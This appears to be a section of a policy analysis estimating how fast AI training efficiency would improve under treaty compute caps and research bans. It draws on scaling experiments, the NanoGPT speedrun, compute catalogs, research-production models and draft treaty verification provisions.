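Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and Josephson gives 10 to 50 at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, which seems to refer to Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in translation, an example that Ho and colleagues quote.

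The estimate of 7.2 comes from a formula in which being a Transformer lowers a model's reducible loss by a fixed percentage, whatever its size. Under this formula, the gain can barely change with scale, rising only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. The formula also compares Transformers with other designs of the same date and attributes the general improvement over the years to time. Gundlach and colleagues compared their Transformer with one fixed older design and let the two improve at different rates as scale increases. If the rates differ, no single figure is right. The gain would be about 8 in tiny models, tens in the models of 2017 and hundreds in those of 2023.

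### How growing compute can look like better algorithms

A hypothetical example shows how this affects estimates of *g*. In year 0, developers adopt a new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10. Every two years, they make their training runs ten times larger, which doubles that factor. They invent nothing else.

| Year | Size of training run (FLOP) | What the old method would need (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
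|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 | 40 |
| 6 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 | 80 |

An analyst who compares each new model with the old method sees efficiency rise by 41 percent a year. Yet a capability that took 10^20 FLOP in year 0 still takes 10^20 FLOP in year 6, so *g* is 1 for a treaty that has to prevent anyone from reaching that capability.

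Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The 8-month halving time (90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months in the conference version by Ho and colleagues) may include growth that depends on the baseline in this way.

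### What a compute cap would stop by itself

If a treaty caps the size of training runs, the apparent gain in the table stops at the row where the cap falls, even if research remains legal. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain from 2012 to 2023 was 155-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.1. Over ten years, a cap at that level might therefore reduce the gain from about 1,700-fold to about 100-fold.

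Much of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, which can happen only once. If nobody found another improvement of that kind, the closest guide to future gains would be the 2.6-fold gain from everything else in the reconstruction, which is only 9 percent a year, not counting any gains from data.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this to treaties. MIRI's draft treaty supports its ban on algorithmic research partly with the claim that compute needs fall threefold a year. If most of that fall came from larger training runs, a cap on training would achieve more than MIRI assumed, and the case for banning research would be weaker. Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion about *AI 2040*, a plan that would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research, because larger runs make scale-dependent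 improvements too big to miss. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at today's scale, so researchers could hardly have overlooked it for long.

Forethought's estimate of the fixed-scale rate is somewhat higher, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. It uses the same 155-fold gain but spreads it over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. (Its other figures also differ from those in the current paper, and apparently come from an earlier version.)

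A cap offers only limited relief. The strictest cap in the treaty drafts, 10^24 FLOP, is small compared with today's largest training runs but millions of times larger than the runs in these experiments. At 10^24 FLOP, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling already save a great deal of compute, and a violator can use both from the first day.

A new scale-dependent method could also cause a sudden jump in efficiency. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP and a newly published method is ten times more efficient at that scale, the significant quantity immediately falls to a tenth, however slow the average rate of progress has been. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to make such methods harder to find, because their advantage may look modest in small tests. Forethought is more cautious about predicting the future from the past. Each new scale of compute may bring different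 improvements within reach, and nobody knows how many remain at the scales developers have already reached.

### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 3,360-fold figure involves extrapolating by a factor of more than 60,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive this figure is to the difference between the two exponents. Changing the difference by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In every case, the two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the gain depends on scale than of how large it is.

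A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues could not search every setting at every size. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. Several found that it hardly does, while one on speech found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs. But Gundlach and colleagues may also understate the role of scale, because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, both from studies in which the gain grows with compute.

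None of these experiments covers post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its main training run. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought suspects that this also works better at scale, since a weak model rarely produces a correct answer to reward, but nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that is right, their total omits a large gain, which a violator could get by post-training a model that somebody else has already trained.

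Data is the other large omission, since Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that fills part of the gap. The experimenters trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

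Those factors multiply to about 44, but the measured gain from changing both together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Even with better data included, the small-scale rate is close to Gundlach's 1.6, although the periods and measures differ.

The gain from better data may shrink in larger models. Poor text does less harm to a large model because it has more capacity to spare, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Most of the datasets were also selections from the same web crawl, and developers can gain only so much by filtering it again. However, the experiment did not test synthetic data or material written by experts.

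### Timed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides another check. Entrants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100s. They may not change the data. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, and the latest took 1.43 minutes, which is 31 times faster. In June 2026, Backlist (2026), a digest of links, reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which brings the total speedup to about 35-fold.

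Much of the 35-fold gain in two years, which works out to nearly sixfold a year, was catching up. Entrants started from a reproduction of a 2019 model and first added what the field had learned since. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. METR reports that Parker Whitfill's separate analysis gives nearly the same rate. Progress was also uneven. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

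The contest measures time, which faster code can reduce without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach estimated the number of operations behind each record and found that nearly all the speedup came from needing fewer of them. Better code and fuller use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the original program was already well optimized, so this figure excludes earlier gains of this kind.

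To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, around $50,000, with the $672 it cost Andrej Karpathy to reproduce the model in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for better software and fuller use of the chips. That is about a fifth of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. He warns that the prices and training details he used could be wrong by a factor of four.

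Karpathy has since cut the cost further with nanochat. The $73 run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s in January 2026, according to his post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The project's Mintlify documentation lists a later run of 2.76 hours, from about February.

Contests like these may overstate general progress because everyone works toward one narrow target. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, says in the project notes (copied at Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*) that some of the winning methods are unlikely to work in larger models. He tried the October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 for 2.5 times less money than Karpathy's reproduction. On the small model, the records at that time were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the starting point. Gundlach also found slightly larger gains in smaller models. Applying the speedrun's rate to 2019 to 2023 gives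 a 6.8-fold gain, compared with the 2.85-fold gain predicted from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach suspects that part of the difference is tuning that works only in the contest and part is real innovations that the experiments missed.

Automated search can do a great deal of this kind of tuning. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants may change little besides the optimizer. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and lowered the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a 2 percent reduction.

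Some methods do transfer to large models, though. The Muon optimizer, introduced in an early record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The ban on changing the data also excludes one of the main sources of progress. When Gundlach added a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it, his estimate rose to 2.2-fold a year.

### Why small released models have improved faster

These fixed-scale rates of 1.6 to 2.2 are far below the catch-up rates of 6 to 60 from released models. Larger training runs can't explain the difference, because the record-low models used less compute. This gap is the most serious objection to relying on a compute cap alone.

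Luck and tuning for well-known tests account for part of the gap. The rest probably comes from real methods that the experiments excluded. The experimental models were trained from scratch on public text, while the developer of a small commercial model can distill a larger one, buy expert data and add reinforcement learning. Gundlach finds it more plausible that data drives most of the progress on specialized tests, such as those in advanced mathematics, than on general text prediction.

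How fast a violator's compute needs fell would therefore depend on which models and data it could obtain. If it had to train from scratch on public text, the experiments suggest that its needs would fall less than twofold a year, apart from any sudden jump. If it could copy strong models and recent datasets, it would be safer to assume the central estimate from released models, which is tenfold a year. A cap would cut off the supply of stronger models to distill, but people would still have the ones they had already downloaded.

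## How much efficiency research would continue with limited compute

Researchers find better training methods mainly by training models and comparing them, which requires compute. A treaty that makes compute scarce could therefore lower *g* without forbidding any research. How far *g* would fall depends on how much compute the experiments need and whether more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

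### What past innovations took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. All 36 went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined rated speed of the hardware. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight Nvidia P100s, an older chip. One H100 is more than ten times as fast as all eight together and could do the same work in about 11 hours.

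Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same arithmetic faster or spread it over more chips, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Developing them can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for splitting a model across chips was developed on hardware about as fast as 500 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under a compute cap. About half would have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits in the treaty drafts are far looser than either cap. The most expensive innovation in the catalog, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85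 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the strictest limit on a single training run. Sixteen H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft, could repeat all of its experiments in about nine months.

For a treaty's purposes, though, "half" is too high. Thirteen of the 36 innovations only rearrange the same arithmetic, so they save time but add nothing to *g*. Of the other 23, only nine took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 did. The hardware result is even weaker evidence about recent work, because Barnett had no hardware figures for any of those eight.

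Newer innovations have taken more compute. Among those that needed a significant amount, the number of operations used to develop each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

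Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and early exploration, so the true amounts were higher. But he points out that researchers could also have managed with less, since they may have used more compute simply because they had it. The totals therefore don't set a minimum. He also leaves out the work of confirming that a method still helps at large scale, which can take far more compute than the original paper. The catalog doesn't cover post-training or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

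Barnett expects researchers to adapt to scarce compute by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones earlier and turning to methods that suit small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that developers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they were scaling up, and that a lasting limit on compute would give them a reason to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories do now. A treaty would then slow research but direct it toward the problem that a violator with a few dozen chips most needs to solve.

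### Whether the largest gains need large experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, seem to disagree with Barnett. From published results, they estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classify all three as compute-dependent, meaning that their gains depend strongly on scale. The innovations that work at any scale had gains of at most 1.7 each. Josephson, a co-author, suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, and says that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

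The Transformer is a counterexample as far as development goes. It gave the largest gain on the list, but its inventors used less compute than almost anyone else in Barnett's catalog. Sanderson and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where "compute-dependent" describes the scale at which a benefit becomes large. They accept that researchers may often discover such methods in small experiments. The two studies therefore mostly measure different things. Barnett measures how much compute the first paper on each innovation used, and counts byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens) and the Transformer as one innovation each. Sanderson and colleagues measure how much each innovation helps, and at what scale.

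Chinchilla scaling, the other large scale-dependent gain, fits Josephson's description better. The research behind it used about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed one of the two biggest known gains, the Transformer, but blocked Chinchilla scaling unless somebody had found a way to discover it with less compute.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, and Josephson disagree about whether researchers confined to small experiments would recognize a method whose benefits appear at larger scales. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. He notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now approach the size of the largest models. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now count experiments using dozens or hundreds of H100s as small. If he is right, a cap of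 a few H100s per research group would stop experiments that have produced much of the progress, but a cap of a few hundred would not.

The training experiments by Sanderson and colleagues can't settle this. They tested two compute-dependent methods in models of about 50 and 110 million parameters (smaller than Josephson's article states). Sparse attention was 0.52 times as efficient as the ordinary method in the smaller model and 0.96 times as efficient in the larger one. The other method, which saves memory, went from 0.67 to 0.93. Both improved with scale, as predicted, but neither became more efficient than the method it replaced. Three methods that should work equally well at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model, which is the figure Josephson reports, but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one.

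Both studies conclude that limiting hardware would not be enough and that governments would also have to pay attention to algorithmic research.

### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides the nearest thing to a real test, because it trained its V3 model while US export controls restricted its access to advanced chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is equivalent to running roughly 1,900 chips for two months. Meta used about eleven times as many chip-hours, 30.84 million on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as comparable to V3 or worse.

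This difference does not amount to an elevenfold gain in efficiency. DeepSeek did some of its arithmetic in lower precision, which lets a chip do more operations per hour. Part of the gap also reflects Meta's choice to train an ordinary dense network, whereas DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design. The two companies trained on different data. DeepSeek's figure covers the training of the finished model but not the research behind it, and some observers doubt the figure altogether.

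The case is also weak evidence about severe scarcity. Although DeepSeek's chief executive said that chip bans, not money, were the company's problem, by Barnett's estimates it used more than 10^23 FLOP on the experiments behind each of three of its main innovations, dozens of times more than a GPT-2-level cap would have allowed. It also drew heavily on other people's research. Of the 17 innovations Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, it had developed only five, and he thinks that number may overstate its share, because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek shows how well a company with thousands of chips can do while better-equipped competitors keep publishing, but a treaty that limited everybody would leave fewer ideas to borrow.

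### Researchers and compute as inputs

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that gives the output for each combination of inputs. For AI research, a common form is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines researchers' work with the compute for their experiments, and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of improvement, because teams duplicate one another's work.

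The effect of a compute cap depends on how researchers and compute combine in R, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing the remaining ones better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

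*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace researchers. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

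But a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments if the models that researchers want to improve keep growing. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted only experiments close to the size of the leading models, by dividing research compute by training compute. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which in this version means that researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

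Here is what the disagreement means for *g*. Suppose that a treaty cuts experiment compute to a hundredth and the number of researchers stays the same. With equal weights on the two inputs and λ = 1, the equation gives these rates just after the cut:

| How researchers and compute combine | Research effort left | *g* if it was 3 | *g* if it was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 35% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
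| In between (σ = 1) | 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The data are too limited to choose between the rows. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the years, it could badly distort the second version, which depends on it. In the first version, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and the lower value makes the inputs weak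 complements.

Even the second version leaves a gap in a treaty, because it depends on the size of an experiment relative to the model that researchers hope to improve. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP is only a ten-thousandth the size of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but a hundredth the size of a 10^24 FLOP run. If a treaty also caps training runs, researchers will aim at smaller models and learn more from their small experiments.

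### What happens when research effort stops growing

A treaty might also freeze experiment compute at its present level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute as the only research input that matters, partly to keep the equations simple. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. So if the growth rate of experiment compute halved, efficiency growth would fall from the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold a year to the square root of 3.5, or about 1.9-fold.

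If research effort stops growing altogether, progress doesn't stop, but it slows down year by year. Solving the equation for a constant R gives

A(t) = (1 + β × k × t)^(1/β)

where A starts at 1 and k is the natural logarithm of *g* before the freeze. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, which makes λ/β about 1. If efficiency has really grown tenfold on the same inputs, the ratio is about 2.1. With effort frozen, including the number of researchers, *g* would develop like this:

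| *g* before the freeze | λ | *g* in the first year | Average *g* over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

Most of the slowdown comes after the first year, so a treaty can't count on much relief at the start.

The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence that progress might fade less than this. The contest has always used eight H100s, and between January 2025 and April 2026 entrants still cut the training time by 57 percent, nearly a twofold speedup a year. METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the labor that went into each record. A 1 percent improvement continued to take about 16 hours of labor as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. That implies a β near zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

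The entrants needed little compute for this. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and said that entrants mostly work on a single H100 until the final tests. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR estimates that the whole contest took about 1,650 hours of human effort, less than one person's working year.

That total leaves out the research that entrants borrowed. METR considers the records since January 2025 mostly original, but it earlier attributed only a 1.6-fold speedup in total to ideas invented in the contest. Training has become 2.3 times faster since that January, so some of the gain must have come from ideas that entrants took or adapted from elsewhere. Entrants also worked on a very small model, where a complete experiment takes minutes.

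### Whether AI systems could make up for missing compute

If labor can replace experiments, AI systems might supply a lot of that labor. Suppose they quadrupled research labor while a treaty cut experiment compute to a hundredth of its previous level. With σ at 2.58, research effort would rise by about a third. With σ at 1, it would fall to a fifth of its previous level, and with σ at 0, the extra labor would achieve nothing. But these AI systems also run on chips, so a compute cap that limits experiments would limit their number too.

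The companies' own figures suggest that AI already helps a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them, all self-reported:

- In an Anthropic survey, the company's technical staff put their productivity gain from its Claude models at about fourfold.
- Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
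- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Its models from 2025 had managed 50 percent.
- OpenAI says that the share of its research compute that goes to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

None of these figures measures how much faster compute needs fall. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, and the OpenAI figure shows what the company spends on AI labor but not what it gets in return.

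METR's independent test found a much smaller effect. It had six models try to improve the March 2026 speedrun record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster. METR equates these gains to one or two human contributions, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the improvement. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no gains that held up in a retest, so the agents are improving and the result may soon be out of date. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

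How the agents spent their money is more relevant to a compute cap. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The agents had constant access to 32 H100s and tried hundreds of small variations, while the human contributors spent most of their effort thinking and testing ideas with little compute. METR attributes part of the waste to its own setup. Still, the agents used compute in place of human insight, and researchers under a cap would need to do the opposite.

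A larger worry is that AI systems could improve the methods that produce the next AI systems, so that progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that for this to happen, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025. If Anthropic's fourfold gain is taken at face value, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. The paper concludes that this feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

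That conclusion depends on *g*. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. Present evidence therefore can't rule out a runaway acceleration, but it doesn't show that one has begun, because the 9 percent estimate is probably too high. Tadepalli's simulations found continuing acceleration about half the time, but his model left out experiment compute, so his result is weak evidence about what would happen under a strict cap on that compute.

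### A range for *g* when research is slowed

For research that stays legal but gets no more compute than it has now, a reasonable range for *g* is 1.3 to 3.2, averaged over about ten years, with a central value of 2. The low end comes from the frozen-effort calculation with a starting rate of 3. The high end assumes that the half of Barnett's innovations that fit under his caps would deliver half of the progress, which on a logarithmic scale reduces a tenfold rate to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The central value is close to the recent pace of the NanoGPT contest.

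The central value of 2 is a judgment about how to weigh three weak pieces of evidence that happen to give similar numbers. Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one improved efficiency, so "half of the progress" is an assumption. The frozen-effort calculation depends on values of β and λ that nobody has measured well, and the contest covers one small model.

The true rate could also lie outside the range. If experiments are as hard to replace as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a hundredfold cut in experiment compute would bring *g* close to 1. If AI systems learned to do research with few experiments, *g* could stay near 10 or rise above it. Better data could also keep the rate up, because a developer can pay experts to write training material without running many experiments. Cautious negotiators should use 3.2 for the long run and something closer to 6 for the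 first year.

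## What a ban on algorithmic research could stop, and what it could not

No government has banned research into more efficient AI training, so nobody has measured *g* under a ban. The available evidence comes from draft treaties, estimates of how many people and chips the research needs, and restrictions in other fields.

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, but those pauses were short and mainly concerned training runs. A company that halts a run keeps its researchers and their half-tested ideas, and can use both when it resumes. The pauses therefore don't show how fast methods would improve if the research itself were illegal. They are more useful for judging a compute cap, because they show that developers can stop large runs when they choose to.

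### What the drafts prohibit

The most detailed text, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, mainly targets any new training method for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such systems. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into ways of spreading training across many small sites, which would help a developer avoid monitored facilities. The treaty's technical body classes each restricted activity as either controlled, which means governments monitor and report it, or prohibited. Governments may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and must prevent anyone in their territory from doing it.

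Research on specific applications stays legal, including work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks. The technical body can also let developers of self-driving cars or medical technology exceed the training limits.

The ban's reach depends largely on how regulators interpret the word "dramatically". The 77 records that METR counted in the NanoGPT speedrun together made training 31 times faster, but the average record was less than 5 percent faster than the one before. A regulator who judged each step separately might have allowed most of them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would close this gap by restricting every improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier AI. That wording would also cover much ordinary engineering, such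 as making a chatbot cheaper to run. The draft also restricts research into all kinds of AI other than machine learning. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal keeps the narrower wording.

Scher and colleagues add a list of approved methods. A developer who wants to train with more than 10^22 FLOP must submit the code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the list. (The book's draft has no list, and a run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days.)

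The list keeps new methods off the large declared clusters, which a covert team would otherwise want to use for its final training run. Scher (2026) catalogs 28 measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and considers a check for novel methods especially valuable. But he acknowledges that the check can't stop someone from both discovering and using a method on hidden chips, which is the case a tolerance has to account for. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and the experiments behind the Transformer took about 1/250 of that.

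The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on people to find prohibited research directly. Officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organizations whose legal work resembles the banned kind. Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not bind them. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests paying for information, as a US program for reporting financial violations does. That program offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects whistleblower programs and interviews to work well.

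Acting on a tip could be harder. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The book's draft requires only a majority of a 15-member council. The treaty against chemical weapons does not let a country refuse an inspection of this kind, though Scher notes that no country has used one.

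### How many people have the skills

Watching researchers is practical only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. After allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, such as Anthropic and xAI, they estimate about 5,000 researchers at the top companies. They also cite the head of an Amazon AI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics.

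The low figures are plausible for people who can build a frontier model. A tolerance depends on a different skill, reducing the compute needed for a capability that already exists. The NanoGPT speedrun, which is timed on eight H100s, required this skill, and its human entrants together put in less than one person's working year. That is much closer to a university group's work than to running a frontier project, so the conference figure is probably a better guide than the company figure. A government planning a covert program could also train new people, who would not appear on any list of today's researchers.

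The count also covers only humans. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. He argues that a violator will need only chips once the systems are good enough.

### Efficiency gains that would continue

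When a ban began, AI companies would already know methods they had not published. Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to press reports relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer today. Such knowledge is easy to carry away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

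The size of this backlog is uncertain, but Scher suggests open research is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Six months of progress would reduce compute needs by a factor of 1.7 at a *g* of 3 and 3.2 at a *g* of 10.

Mertens and colleagues found larger differences between companies. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. The compute that major developers needed for a fixed score fell 50-fold, and companies' own techniques contributed about as much to that fall as shared progress did. Some of these advantages come from private datasets or larger models used as teachers, which a departing employee can't reproduce from memory.

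A one-time reduction by a factor of about 3 (range 2 to 7) therefore seems reasonable for a violator who obtains the unpublished methods. If negotiators base C₀ on the most efficient closed model they know of, that figure already includes much of the gain from these methods, and they should avoid counting it twice.

A ban might spread some of this knowledge, because many of the people who have it would lose their jobs. After the Cold War, an international center kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work to prevent such a spread, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a model. Inspectors from rival governments would also see the code of every monitored training run, and the draft lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks.

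Research that remained legal would also produce efficiency gains. A better optimizer for a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and nobody can reliably tell in advance where a method will be useful. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application, so reviewers under the draft might have approved the most important efficiency gain of the past decade.

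Ho suspects that better data is behind most of the recent gains. It may be the hardest improvement to ban, because paying experts to write training material doesn't look like algorithmic research. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated data or on the subjects that training data may cover, but he expects data improvements to be hard to define and detect.

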